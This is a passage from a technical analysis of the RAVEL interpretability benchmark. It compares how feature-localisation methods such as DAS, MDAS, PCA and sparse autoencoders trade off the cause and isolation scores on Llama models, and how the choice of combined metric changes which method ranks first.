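| PCA | 53.8 | 24.4 | 39.1 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
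| MDAS | 48.2 | 83.0 | 65.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| MDBM | 47.7 | 60.0 | 53.9 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| RLAP | 45.5 | 56.2 | 50.9 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| DBM | 42.5 | 57.1 | 49.8 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| SAE | 32.0 | 61.6 | 46.8 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

Fourteen pairs reverse and seven agree, so tau is −0.33. Among the five supervised methods it is again zero.

DAS and MDAS each score about 16 points higher on cause here than on unfamiliar entities, whereas PCA gains less than one point. So PCA ranks first in the Entity setting partly because learned subspaces work less well on entities that weren't in their training data. On familiar entities, DAS beats PCA on both scores. MDAS rises from sixth to third on cause and now beats MDBM, DBM, the adversarial probe and the sparse autoencoder on both scores, though it leads MDBM by only half a point on cause.

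That leaves a choice between DAS, which scores 15 points higher on cause, and MDAS, which scores 32 points higher on isolation. The gap on cause is the same size in the Entity setting. The gap on isolation is wider with familiar entities, because DAS loses 14 points there and MDAS loses only about five.

### From cities to verbs

The averages combine entity types on which the methods behave very differently. The next table gives the method with the highest cause score for each type, and Kendall's tau between the methods' ranking by cause score and their ranking by isolation score.

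| Entity type | Highest cause (Entity) | Tau (Entity) | Highest cause (Context) | Tau (Context) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | DAS, 73.0% | −0.14 | DAS, 75.3% | −0.14 |
| Nobel laureate | PCA, 50.9% | −0.52 | MDAS, 51.5% | 0.05 |
| Verb | PCA, 78.6% | −0.90 | DBM, 67.7% | −0.71 |
| Physical object | PCA, 52.9% | −0.33 | DAS, 65.4% | −0.05 |
| Occupation | PCA, 41.1% | −0.33 | DAS, 59.0% | −0.33 |

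MDAS ranks first and PCA last on isolation for all five entity types in both settings. Four different methods rank first on cause at least once. For familiar laureates and physical objects, the two rankings are practically unrelated, though MDAS ranks first on both scores for laureates.

The sparse autoencoder ranks second on isolation in the Entity setting, but not for every entity type. It is second on cities and verbs, fourth on physical objects, fifth on occupations and sixth on laureates. The published scores put the loosest limit on damage from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction for laureates and occupations, so that damage, rather than the classifier's selection of entries, may explain part of its low ranks there.

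On cities, some methods contrast sharply, but the order as a whole reverses only weakly between cause and isolation. For unfamiliar cities, DAS scores 73.0% on cause and 51.3% on isolation, while the sparse autoencoder scores 23.7% and 81.9%. But PCA, which leads on cause for the other four types, is only sixth here, with 42.2%. MDAS scores 57.1% on cause and 89.8% on isolation, higher on both than PCA, the adversarial probe and the sparse autoencoder.

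For a city's country, the DAS feature scored 83.8% on cause and 30.1% on isolation, while the MDAS feature scored 65.6% on cause and 82.7% on isolation. The DAS feature is more useful for finding out whether the country can be changed at all from this point in the network, but the MDAS feature is much better for changing the country while leaving the language and timezone as they were.

On unfamiliar verbs, the order of the methods almost completely reverses. Only one of the 21 pairs keeps its order, with DAS ahead of MDBM on both scores. PCA scores 78.6% on cause and 4.0% on isolation, while MDAS scores 8.8% and 90.2%. The attributes probably explain much of this. A verb's definition, past tense, pronunciation and singular form all depend on which verb it is, and almost every verb has its own value for each. A swap that turns one verb into another therefore changes all four answers. To change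 the past tense of an unfamiliar verb and keep its singular form, a method would need a direction for the past tense that doesn't depend on which word it is, and the model may not have one. The linear probes that couldn't read the pronunciation of unfamiliar verbs did no better on the past tense and the singular, and reached only 3% on the definition.

MDAS's Disentangle score of 49.5% on verbs is therefore weak evidence that it located the attribute. Llama2-7B answers the verb prompts correctly 95.1% of the time, so a swap that changed nothing would score about 95% on isolation and close to zero on cause, for a Disentangle score of nearly 48%. MDAS's cause scores are only 1.2% for the past tense and 2.5% for the singular.

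Verbs also affect several places in the overall order. Without verbs in the Entity averages, MDAS rises from sixth to fourth on cause, with 38.4%. PCA's clear lead on cause nearly disappears, with PCA at 46.8%, DAS at 46.6% and MDBM at 46.2%. The reversal between the cause and isolation orders doesn't depend on verbs, since tau stays at −0.43.

Some attributes do little to separate the methods by cause score. No method gave an unfamiliar laureate the source's birth year in more than 2.3% of swaps. Isolation scores for the same features range from 30.8% for PCA to 98.6% for DBM, so the methods differ greatly in how much they disturb other attributes.

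### Averages that describe no feature

A method's average can also combine features from opposite ends of the scale. The sparse autoencoder averages 44.0% on cause and 52.1% on isolation for unfamiliar verbs, but none of its four features has moderate scores on both.

| SAE feature for | Cause (%) | Isolation (%) | Average of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 87.3 | 15.4 | 51.4 |
| Singular | 82.3 | 14.3 | 48.3 |
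| Definition | 3.5 | 93.4 | 48.5 |
| Pronunciation | 3.0 | 85.4 | 44.2 |

Swapping the past-tense and singular features changes nearly everything, while swapping the other two has almost no effect. DAS shows a similar pattern on the same verbs, scoring 92.0% on cause and 11.9% on isolation for the past tense, but 12.0% on cause and 90.3% on isolation for the definition.

This pattern matters because Huang and colleagues chose each method's settings by the Disentangle score. As the table shows, a feature that changes nearly everything and one that changes nearly nothing can both score around 50%. When two such settings nearly tie, a small difference in the tuning data can determine which one is kept, and so change the reported cause score by 80 points while barely changing the Disentangle score.

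The cause and isolation ranks therefore compare the methods at the settings that gave each its best compromise. They don't show how high each method could score on cause if tuned for cause alone. Large features tend to favor cause, and the chosen PCA features were mostly the largest available, while RLAP's were often small, so part of the 15-point gap between PCA and RLAP on cause may come from how much of the hidden state each one swaps.

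### How firm are the ranks?

Huang and colleagues report one test run for each method, without error bars. There are many test pairs (about 4,000 to 15,000 for each entity type in the Entity setting), but they reuse the same entities. A quarter of the 400 physical objects is only 100, so a method that happens to do badly on a few of them will do badly on many pairs.

At least one published result looks like it came from a failed run. In the Context setting, the DAS feature for a laureate's birth year scores 7.5% on cause and 13.9% on isolation. Leaving the model unchanged would have scored far higher on isolation and barely lower on cause. DAS scored 72.7% on isolation for the same attribute with unfamiliar laureates, which ought to be the harder test. If it had done as well here, its average isolation score in the Context setting would rise by about 2.4 points, but it would still rank sixth.

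A later paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), gives a rough idea of the noise in these scores. Chanin ran SAEBench's version of the test five times on the same autoencoder for Google's Gemma-2-2B model, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation was 1.9 points for the cause score and 1.8 for the isolation score. The Disentangle score, which is the average of the two, was much more repeatable, with a standard deviation of just 0.1. Independent errors would have given the average a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the errors must have nearly cancelled. When a rerun scored higher on cause, it scored lower on isolation by almost the same amount.

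Chanin calculates from these reruns that two single runs must differ by at least 7.5 points on cause for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. The same formula gives about 7.1 points for isolation. In the Entity setting, no two neighboring methods in the cause order are 7.5 points apart, so their exact ranks mean little. In the isolation order, only MDAS, in first place, and PCA, in last, differ reliably from their neighbors.

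The reversal is better supported than the methods' individual ranks. In the Entity setting, nine of the 15 reversed pairs differ by more than the threshold on both scores, including PCA against MDAS, PCA against the sparse autoencoder, and DAS against MDAS. None of the six pairs that agree differs by that much on both scores. This is only a rough check, since the thresholds come from another model and a single autoencoder. They may be too high, because a smaller autoencoder for the same model varied less, by 0.8 points on cause and 1.1 on isolation, and an average over five entity types should be steadier than one test. They may also be too low, because Chanin's reruns hold the autoencoder fixed, while the published results also include chance variation from training. When Chanin trained four similar autoencoder variants from three seeds each, a different variant ranked first on cause with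 each seed.

The comparison between cities and the other entity types is also weakened by a difference in layers, since Huang and colleagues intervened at layer 16 for cities and at layer 7 for everything else. For the country feature that MDAS found, isolation rose from about 50% at layer 8 to about 80% at layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. The reversal could therefore be strong on verbs and weak on cities partly because verbs were tested at an early layer and cities at a middle one.

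The order may not hold for another model either. Sun and colleagues tested MDAS on Llama3-8B, with new prompts about familiar entities, and it averaged 64.4% on cause and 87.4% on isolation over the five types (again a new calculation from their figures). The corresponding figures in the Context setting on Llama2-7B are 48.2% and 83.0%. On verbs, MDAS's cause score was 74.3% on Llama3-8B and 26.8% on Llama2-7B, with nearly the same isolation. The experiments also differed in other ways, since Sun and colleagues kept only the past tense and the singular for verbs, and reported the best layer between 10 and 15. But MDAS scored only 17.3% and 24.3% on cause for those two attributes in the earlier experiment. Its low cause score on verbs there may come from Llama2-7B, from the use of layer 7, or from both.

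In the same experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a second network, HyperDAS, to choose both the tokens and the subspace for each swap. Its better version averaged 72.5% on cause and 96.8% on isolation, ahead of MDAS on both, so the order of these two methods is the same on either average. Their main results cover only these two methods, so they don't show where PCA, DAS or the masks would rank on Llama3-8B. Huang and colleagues advise running the benchmark on a new model before choosing a method for it.

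## Why does a gain on one score tend to cost the other?

Part of the trade-off comes from how much of the hidden state a method swaps. If a researcher swaps nothing, every attribute keeps the base entity's value, and if the researcher swaps the whole state, the attributes tend to change together. When a method can swap more or less of the state, its published scores depend partly on the amount chosen. But methods that swap similar amounts can get very different scores, because the scores also depend on what the method trains on and how the model stores the attributes.

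### Swapping more of the hidden state

Huang and colleagues tested each method at three feature sizes, from about 1% to about 50% of the method's coordinates. As the feature grew, cause scores generally rose and isolation scores generally fell. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to first order, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of a hidden state add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. As a feature keeps growing, the effect of swapping it must therefore end up close to that of swapping the whole state.

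PCA's best features were mostly its largest, and swapping them seems to have come close to full replacement. Its Disentangle scores are almost the same as those of full replacement, at 39.5% against 40.5% on unfamiliar entities and 39.1% against 39.5% on familiar ones. On unfamiliar verbs, swapping PCA's past-tense feature produced the source verb's past tense 95.3% of the time but preserved the other attributes only 4.6% of the time, as would happen if the swap simply replaced one verb with another. PCA therefore probably ranks first on cause more because of how much it swaps than because of which directions it found.

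But a large swap doesn't guarantee a high cause score. For the language of unfamiliar cities, PCA scored only 33.3% on cause and 34.2% on isolation, while DAS scored 74.0% on cause with about the same isolation score, 36.3%. Cause scores vary just as much among small features. The adversarial probe and MDAS can both work with only a few percent of the state. For the continent of unfamiliar cities, they had similar isolation scores, 89.4% and 92.1%, but the probe scored 21.0% on cause and MDAS scored 69.2%.

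So size mostly determines where a method falls on its own curve, and some methods have better curves than others. The benefit of extra size is also limited. The cause and isolation scores of full replacement add up to 81 points on unfamiliar entities, so even copying the whole state at this token changed the target as intended in at most 81% of cases.

Selecting more entries can also make a selection procedure look better than it is. *A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces* measures how much of a learned subspace's effect a few dictionary entries can recover, with an equal number of randomly chosen entries as a control. It classifies its RAVEL results as degenerate on this control and warns that high recovery alone is not evidence of meaningful selection.

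### Each published pair is one point on a curve

For unfamiliar cities, the sparse autoencoder's country feature scored 70.0% on cause and 40.4% on isolation, while its language feature scored 5.0% on cause and 91.8% on isolation. Both features come from the same kind of dictionary at the same layer, so the scores for one feature don't show whether the autoencoder generally scores higher on cause or on isolation.

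The balance between the two scores can reverse even for the same attribute. The autoencoder's feature for the biological category of an object scored 7.9% on cause and 94.2% on isolation with unfamiliar objects, but 70.0% and 39.9% with familiar ones. The Disentangle scores were much closer, at 51% and 55%. The reversal seems more likely to come from a near-tie on the tuning data between a small feature and a large one than from a change of this size in how well the dictionary captures plants and animals.

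A proper comparison of two methods would vary the size of both and check which has the higher cause score at the same isolation score. Sun and colleagues plot such curves on Llama3-8B for MDAS, their own HyperDAS and a sparse autoencoder, and they also find the trade-off with size.

The procedure for selecting dictionary entries can also change the two scores. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues select entries with a binary mask trained on swaps, where RAVEL used a classifier. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports SAEBench scores for an autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2B. Over five training seeds, it averaged 69.8% on cause and 73.6% on isolation, with standard deviations of about two points. The autoencoder in RAVEL averaged 29.2% on cause and 67.9% on isolation. The model and the dictionary differ as well, so the mask can't explain the whole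 difference, but low cause scores are evidently not inherent to sparse autoencoders.

### What the isolation loss changes

DAS and MDAS make a cleaner comparison because they learn the same kind of subspace and differ only in that MDAS adds an isolation loss. Adding that loss lowered the cause score by about 15 points in both settings, but it raised the isolation score enough to increase the Disentangle score by 3.6 points on unfamiliar entities and 8.3 on familiar ones.

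For unfamiliar cities, every attribute shows the exchange, though at very different rates.

| City attribute | DAS cause / isolation (%) | MDAS cause / isolation (%) | Change in cause | Change in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 / 67.3 | 69.2 / 92.1 | −17.2 | +24.8 |
| Country | 83.8 / 30.1 | 65.6 / 82.7 | −18.2 | +52.6 |
| Language | 74.0 / 36.3 | 51.7 / 86.4 | −22.3 | +50.1 |
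| Latitude | 63.2 / 52.7 | 47.6 / 91.4 | −15.6 | +38.7 |
| Longitude | 56.6 / 50.3 | 46.0 / 93.1 | −10.6 | +42.8 |
| Timezone | 74.0 / 71.0 | 62.4 / 92.9 | −11.6 | +21.9 |

Huang and colleagues also mapped which attributes each feature changed. Swapping the DAS feature for any city attribute tended to change the continent and timezone too. Swapping the continent feature, for example, produced the source city's timezone 62% of the time. Some overlap is expected, because most timezones in the data begin with a continent's name, as in "Europe/Paris". With MDAS, the unwanted changes were mostly small.

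Training with the isolation loss doesn't always lower the cause score. For the country of birth of familiar laureates, DAS and MDAS both scored 72.8% on cause, but DAS scored 37.1% on isolation and MDAS scored 86.6%. In that case, DAS was swapping directions that changed other attributes without raising its cause score.

Training can also lower the isolation loss by weakening the feature. Li and colleagues trained MDAS to isolate a city's language at layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled pairs about language five times as often as pairs about the other attributes, which should favor the cause score. Swapping the feature still produced the predicted output only 14.3% of the time on held-out data. To see where the feature worked, they swapped it between all pairs of test cities and grouped the cities whose swaps succeeded in both directions. English-speaking cities formed one consistent group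 and Spanish-speaking cities another, each with about 98% accuracy. Swaps among the remaining cities mostly failed.

Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS isolated the language only by collapsing it into a few coarse clusters. The groups are weak evidence even for those clusters. Cities within a group share a language, so a feature that transferred almost nothing would produce much the same groups. MDAS had a similar weakness on Llama2-7B, where its language feature for familiar cities scored 20.0% on cause and 90.3% on isolation.

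Outside RAVEL, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of finding a direction that pushes Llama 3.1 8B from one concept to another. The side effect is the share of correct answers about a third concept that become wrong under the same push. A direction found by averaging inputs scored 0.16 for the intended effect and 0.06 for the side effect. A direction from a support vector machine (a linear classifier) scored 0.35 and 0.19, so both effects were larger. The paper's own method, LHE, scored 0.56 and 0.21, which is 21 points higher than the classifier's direction on the intended effect and two points higher on the side effect. Each method pushes along a single direction, so the number of dimensions can't explain these differences, but the strength of the push may differ between methods.

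### HyperDAS improves both scores

Sun and colleagues got a larger improvement with HyperDAS, which also chooses where in the prompt to swap. It receives a description such as "the country of a city" and can attend to the target model's hidden states on both prompts. It pairs tokens in the base prompt with tokens in the source prompt, reflects a fixed 128-dimensional subspace into a new position, and swaps within that subspace at the paired tokens. Like MDAS, it trains for both cause and isolation.

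The table breaks down its lead over MDAS on Llama3-8B by entity type.

| Entity type | MDAS cause / isolation (%) | HyperDAS cause / isolation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 |
| Occupation | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 |
| Physical object | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 |
| Verb | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 |

The average Disentangle score rose from 76.0% to 84.7%. On cities and verbs, the cause and isolation scores both rose by 15 points or more, and neither score fell by more than 0.7 points on any entity type. At least some of the trade-off between the two scores in MDAS is therefore avoidable.

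The choice of token may be one reason. MDAS always swaps at the last token of the entity's name, whereas HyperDAS selected several tokens 53% of the time. For three-token city names, HyperDAS nearly always took the value from the last token of the source city's name but tended to write it into the second-to-last token of the base city's name.

HyperDAS also has more freedom than a method that must find one feature for an attribute, since its subspace can depend on the two prompts. Without a safeguard, it learned to detect which attribute the base prompt asked about and to change nothing if that wasn't the attribute in the description. This shortcut gives excellent isolation without separating the attributes. Sun and colleagues blocked it by hiding the mention of the attribute and all tokens after it. Their result shows that better scores on both tests are possible, but it is less clear that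 a single fixed subspace could achieve them.

Training for both cause and isolation doesn't guarantee a balance either. One version of HyperDAS had to treat the base and source prompts symmetrically when choosing tokens, and was trained on all five entity types at once. It averaged 12.0% on cause and 97.6% on isolation. In another experiment, on cities, Sun and colleagues removed the learned subspace, so the network could only swap whole hidden states. It scored 0.8% on cause and 97.4% on isolation. A network that can't separate the attributes can still pass most of the isolation tests by changing almost nothing. The training data for cities also had more isolation examples (49,500) than cause examples (34,899).

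Verbs had the opposite balance, with 70,003 cause examples and 14,396 isolation examples. If MDAS trained on the same mixture without reweighting, this may help explain why its cause score on verbs was much higher on Llama3-8B than on Llama2-7B, where the two parts of the loss had equal weight.

### A worked example in two dimensions

A small example shows how one direction can pass both tests when more obvious choices fail. Suppose a model reads attribute A along one unit direction, $a$, and attribute B along another, $b$. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.6 (about 53°). The model's answer depends only on the sign of each reading. Both readings are $1$ for the base input and $-1$ for the source input. A successful swap for A makes the A reading negative and keeps the B reading positive.

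Swapping along a unit direction $u$ changes the reading along $a$ to

$$a\cdot h_{\text{new}} = a\cdot h + (a\cdot u)\,\big(u\cdot(h'-h)\big)$$

and the same formula holds for $b$. The obvious choice is $u = a$. The source and base differ by −2 along $a$, so A's reading goes from 1 to −1. B's reading changes by $0.6 \times (-2) = -1.2$ and becomes −0.2. A has changed, but so has B.

Swapping only along the direction perpendicular to $b$ protects B completely, so its reading stays at 1. Since $a$ is 0.6 of $b$ plus 0.8 of this perpendicular direction, the inputs differ along the perpendicular by $(-2 + 1.2)/0.8 = -1$. A's reading therefore changes by $0.8 \times (-1) = -0.8$, to 0.2, and neither answer changes.

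A third choice is the direction 45° from the bisector of $a$ and $b$, on A's side. It is about 18° from $a$ and 72° from $b$. The inputs differ by about −1.58 along it, so A's reading falls by 1.5 and B's by 0.5.

| What is swapped | A reads | B reads | Cause test | Isolation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | fails | passes |
| The whole plane | −1 | −1 | passes | fails |
| Along A's direction | −1 | −0.2 | passes | fails |
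| At right angles to B's direction | 0.2 | 1 | fails | passes |
| 45° from the bisector, on A's side | −0.5 | 0.5 | passes | passes |

If every reading is either 1 or −1, the last direction passes both tests not just for this pair but for every combination in which the two inputs differ on A. Swapping along A's direction fails the isolation test in half of those combinations, and swapping at right angles to B's direction fails the cause test in a quarter of them. These failures are much more common when A and B are correlated, as country and language are, because pairs like $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ then make up most of the data.

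Joint training can find such a direction, but the example suggests why the cause score may then fall. For this pair, the direction that changes A's reading most lies about 13° from the bisector, between the bisector and $a$. Swapping along it gives $(-1.12, -0.67)$. A loss that rewards only the change in A pulls the subspace towards B, because the source differs from the base on B as well. Adding a loss for B pulls it back towards 45°, where A's reading is only −0.5. That reading is enough to change the answer in a model without noise. In a real network, other influences on the answer would sometimes outweigh a reading of −0.5 but not one of −1.12, which would produce the drop in cause score from DAS to MDAS.

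How much room there is depends on the angle between the attributes. If $\varphi$ is the angle between $u$ and the bisector, on A's side, and $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $b$, the readings after the swap are

$$A = -\cos 2\varphi - \tan\tfrac{\theta}{2}\,\sin 2\varphi, \qquad B = -\cos 2\varphi + \tan\tfrac{\theta}{2}\,\sin 2\varphi$$

Both tests pass when $\varphi$ is within $\theta/4$ of 45°. When $\cos\theta$ is 0.6, that range runs from about 32° to 58°. When $\cos\theta$ is 0.95, the range is 9° wide, and the best direction gives readings of about −0.16 and 0.16, so a little noise would make either answer wrong. When the two attributes share a direction, no swap can pass both tests.

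All these swaps measure the difference between the inputs along one direction and write the change along that same direction. An oblique swap uses two directions. It could measure the difference along $a$ and write the change at right angles to $b$, which gives exactly $(-1, 1)$. *PaCE* (2024), a method for removing concepts from hidden states, uses the same principle. It splits the state into components along many concept directions and removes only the unwanted one. *LEACE* (2023), which erases concepts so that linear classifiers can't detect them, gives a two-dimensional example where an oblique projection changes the data half as much as a perpendicular one, measured by mean squared distance.

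PCA, the adversarial probe, DAS and MDAS all use perpendicular projections, so some of their difficulty in scoring well on both may come from the form of the swap. Oblique swaps, however, can move the state too far when attributes are nearly parallel. At a cosine of 0.95, the swap would have to move the state about three times the distance between the base and the source, probably to a point that no real prompt produces.

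### Attributes that resist separation

The angle in the example is a property of the model, and no method can change it. A small angle may be why every supervised method struggled to separate country from language and latitude from longitude. Huang and colleagues found that language and continent could be separated, so not every pair of geographical attributes has this problem.

The isolation score understates the problem because it is an average over several attributes. The MDAS country feature scored 82.7% on isolation for unfamiliar cities. If swapping it left the continent, latitude, longitude and timezone correct 93% of the time (about the highest overall rate for any MDAS city feature), the language stayed correct only about 42% of the time.

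The link between country and language may be knowledge that the model ought to have. If an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) treats a change in the language spoken in Rome as a correct consequence. RAVEL counts the same change as an isolation failure.

Latitude and longitude need another explanation, since neither determines the other. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) uses linear probes to read both coordinates from Llama-2's hidden states at the last token of a place name. But two directions can be distinct enough for probes to read both coordinates and still too similar to swap one coordinate without changing the other. The vectors that HyperDAS uses to position its subspace were highly similar for latitude and longitude, which is consistent with this explanation. Both answers are also numbers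 from the same range, so the two attributes may share the directions that influence which number the model outputs.

These pairs are hard to separate, but it is possible. The MDAS latitude feature scored 91.4% on isolation for unfamiliar cities. Even if every isolation failure were a wrong longitude, the longitude would have stayed correct 57% of the time. The latitude changed as intended in 47.6% of swaps.

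Researchers who edit a model's weights face a similar problem. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) uses the cosine similarity between a model's representations of two facts to predict whether editing one will disturb the other. The cosine plays a similar role in the two-dimensional example, although the paper's two facts can concern different entities.

Applying one method at different depths gives the best evidence that the model contributes to the trade-off. In Llama2-7B, the cause score of MDAS's country feature was already fairly high at layer 8, but its isolation score was much better at layer 16. The loss and the data were the same, so the hidden states must have become easier to separate. Before layer 8, the features failed on unfamiliar cities and had low cause scores. In Llama3-8B, the Disentangle scores of both MDAS and HyperDAS for cities peaked at a similar depth, around layer 15.

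## How much does the winner depend on how the two scores are combined?

On unfamiliar entities, MDAS has the highest Disentangle score, but other reasonable ways of combining the same two scores put DAS or MDBM first. The baselines, thresholds and harmonic means below are new calculations from the tables of Huang and colleagues. They are all based on scores for features tuned for the equal-weight average, and tuning for a different combination could have produced different features.

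### What would an intervention score if it changed nothing?

If a swap left the hidden state unchanged, the model's answers would stay the same. The cause score would then be close to zero, provided that the two entities have different values for the attribute, as they seem to in nearly all the published pairs. The isolation score would equal the model's own accuracy on the prompts, which for Llama2-7B is between 94.3% and 97.1%, depending on the entity type. The Disentangle score would therefore be 47% to 49%, with an average of 47.7%.

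The true figure may be slightly higher, because the model is probably more accurate than average on the prompts in the isolation test. Swapping DBM's feature for a laureate's birth year left 98.6% of the other answers correct, although the model's average accuracy on laureates is 94.3%. The baseline can't exceed 50% as long as the values differ, since isolation can't exceed 100%.

Several methods score barely above the estimate for leaving the model alone, or below it. On unfamiliar entities, full replacement (40.5%) and PCA (39.5%) are clearly below it. The sparse autoencoder (48.6%) and the adversarial probe (48.8%) are about one point above it, which is too small a gap to tell whether they are better. MDAS (60.1%) is about 12 points above it. On familiar entities, the autoencoder drops to 46.8%, while MDAS's lead over the estimate grows to 18 points.

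A score near the baseline means that a method gains about as much on cause as it loses on isolation, not that it has no effect. The table shows both amounts for unfamiliar entities, in percentage points, with the differences computed before rounding.

| Method | Gained on cause | Lost on isolation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 32.5 | 7.6 | +24.8 |
| DAS | 47.7 | 30.3 | +17.5 |
| MDBM | 46.8 | 34.7 | +12.0 |
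| DBM | 43.3 | 34.5 | +8.9 |
| RLAP | 38.3 | 36.1 | +2.2 |
| SAE | 29.2 | 27.5 | +1.7 |
| PCA | 53.1 | 69.6 | −16.5 |

Each method's lead over doing nothing on the Disentangle score is half of its difference. MDAS gains more than four points of cause for each point of isolation it loses, whereas the autoencoder and the adversarial probe gain about one.

A perfect transfer of the whole entity would also score about 48%, with a high cause score and an isolation score near zero. Tanyel and Ayvaz expect full replacement to fail on RAVEL, but under a plain average, a method that fails the isolation test loses only half the score. Full replacement scores below 48% because it also sometimes fails to transfer the target attribute.

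Other baselines can make a method look better. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, and its Disentangle score fell from 69.7% to 29.0%. An autoencoder with random weights scored 29.1%. The shuffled and random autoencoders presumably damage the hidden state, which makes them score much worse than no intervention. The intact autoencoder beats them by about 40 points, but it beats no intervention by only about 20 points if Gemma answers nearly all the prompts correctly.

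A clear lead over doing nothing also does not prove that a method has found the model's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders while holding some of their components at or near random values. These scored 0.73 on a RAVEL test of causal editing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders.

### How far can the weight move before the winner changes?

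If the cause score $C$ has weight $w$ and the isolation score $I$ has the rest, the combined score is

$$S_w = wC + (1-w)I$$

When one method leads by $\Delta C$ on cause and trails by $\Delta I$ on isolation, the two tie at

$$w = \frac{\Delta I}{\Delta I + \Delta C}$$

On unfamiliar entities, DAS scores 15.3 points higher than MDAS on cause and 22.6 points lower on isolation, so the two tie when the weight on cause is $22.6/37.9 \approx 0.60$. The next table gives the leader at every weight, counting doing nothing as a method.

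| Leader | Weight on cause, unfamiliar entities | Weight on cause, familiar entities |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | below 0.19 | below 0.21 |
| MDAS | 0.19 to 0.60 | 0.21 to 0.68 |
| DAS | 0.60 to 0.88 | above 0.68 |
| PCA | above 0.88 | never |

DAS overtakes MDAS on unfamiliar entities once cause counts about one and a half times as much as isolation. On familiar entities, cause has to count about twice as much. PCA wins only if cause counts more than seven times as much as isolation, and only on unfamiliar entities. (Full replacement, which has no published breakdown, might win at that end too.)

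Weighting the cause and isolation scores equally gives the target attribute more weight than any other attribute. A feature for a city's country has one target attribute and five others that should stay unchanged, so counting all six equally would give cause a weight of only one sixth. For the other entity types, it would be one fifth or one quarter. With these weights, MDAS would average 75.0% on unfamiliar entities and doing nothing would average 74.1%. This is a good reason to give cause more weight than its share of the attributes, since a score that hardly separates the best method from no method is of little use.

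### Combining the scores with a harmonic mean

The harmonic mean is a common alternative when a method has to do well on two measures at once:

$$H = \frac{2CI}{C+I} = \frac{C+I}{2} - \frac{(C-I)^2}{2(C+I)}$$

The second form shows that the harmonic mean is the plain average minus a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between the scores. MDAS has a gap of 55 points on unfamiliar entities and loses 12.7 points to the penalty, while DAS has a gap of 17 points and loses only 1.3. The harmonic mean is zero if either score is zero, so a method that does nothing scores zero.

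Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, chose the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity for this reason. Completeness measures how fully an intervention transforms the target property, and selectivity measures how little it disturbs the others. They intervened on BERT, an earlier language model from Google, and used separately trained probes to check the altered hidden state. They describe RAVEL's framework as broadly analogous to their own. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) also reports the harmonic mean of these two measures.

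In Canby and colleagues' main comparison, a plain average of completeness and selectivity would rank all six methods in the same order as the harmonic mean does. The best method scored 1.00 on completeness and 0.72 on selectivity.

In RAVEL, the formula does matter. The table shows three ways to combine the two scores on unfamiliar entities. The middle column averages each score over the entity types, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The last column takes the harmonic mean for each feature, then averages within and across entity types.

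| Method | Plain average (%) | Harmonic mean of the averages (%) | Average of the features' harmonic means (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | **60.1** | 47.4 | 42.1 |
| DAS | 56.5 | **55.1** | 44.6 |
| MDBM | 53.7 | 52.8 | **48.7** |
| DBM | 52.2 | 50.7 | 38.3 |
| RLAP | 48.8 | 46.5 | 35.8 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 40.9 | 25.9 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 34.8 | 28.8 |

Each column has a different winner. The order of combining the two scores and averaging over features doesn't matter with a plain average, but it does with a harmonic mean. Averaging over features first can hide an imbalance between a feature's two scores, which the harmonic mean is meant to penalize.

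A method can score slightly above MDAS on the harmonic mean without ever separating one attribute from another. Suppose a method tossed a coin before each test to decide whether to transfer the whole entity perfectly or do nothing. It would score about 48% on both cause and isolation, so its harmonic mean would also be about 48%, compared with 47.4% for MDAS.

On unfamiliar verbs, two of the sparse autoencoder's features change nearly everything and two change almost nothing. Averaging each score across features and then taking the harmonic mean gives 47.7%, the second highest on verbs. Taking the harmonic mean for each feature and then averaging gives only 15.8%. DAS falls from 51.8% to 24.4% on verbs for the same reason. The feature-by-feature calculation is therefore better for judging whether a method finds balanced features, and it favors MDBM.

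MDBM's win depends heavily on the tuning, though. DBM's feature for an object's size has almost no effect, and its plain average is 50.0% but its harmonic mean is only 3.9%. Tuning for the harmonic mean would probably have selected a feature with more effect. DAS and MDAS might also improve on verbs if tuned this way, so the last column does not fairly compare the methods at their best.

On familiar entities, MDAS scores highest under all three calculations. Averaging each score across features and then taking the harmonic mean gives 61.0% for MDAS and 56.6% for DAS. Taking the harmonic mean for each feature and then averaging gives 58.1% for MDAS, 50.7% for DAS and 49.5% for MDBM.

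### Do verbs decide the result?

The next table breaks down the result on unfamiliar entities for the three leading methods. The harmonic means are computed from each entity type's average scores, and the last column gives the weight on the cause score above which DAS beats MDAS.

| Entity type | DAS (%) | MDBM (%) | MDAS (%) | DAS beats MDAS above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60.3 | 61.8 | 69.8 | 0.71 |
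| Nobel laureate | 49.0 | 49.4 | 49.0 | 0.84 |
| Verb | 51.8 | 47.0 | 16.0 | 0.47 |
| Physical object | 52.4 | 54.7 | 48.9 | 0.49 |
| Occupation | 48.5 | 47.9 | 42.5 | 0.64 |
| All five | 55.1 | 52.8 | 47.4 | 0.60 |
| All except verbs | 55.5 | 53.9 | 53.3 | 0.69 |

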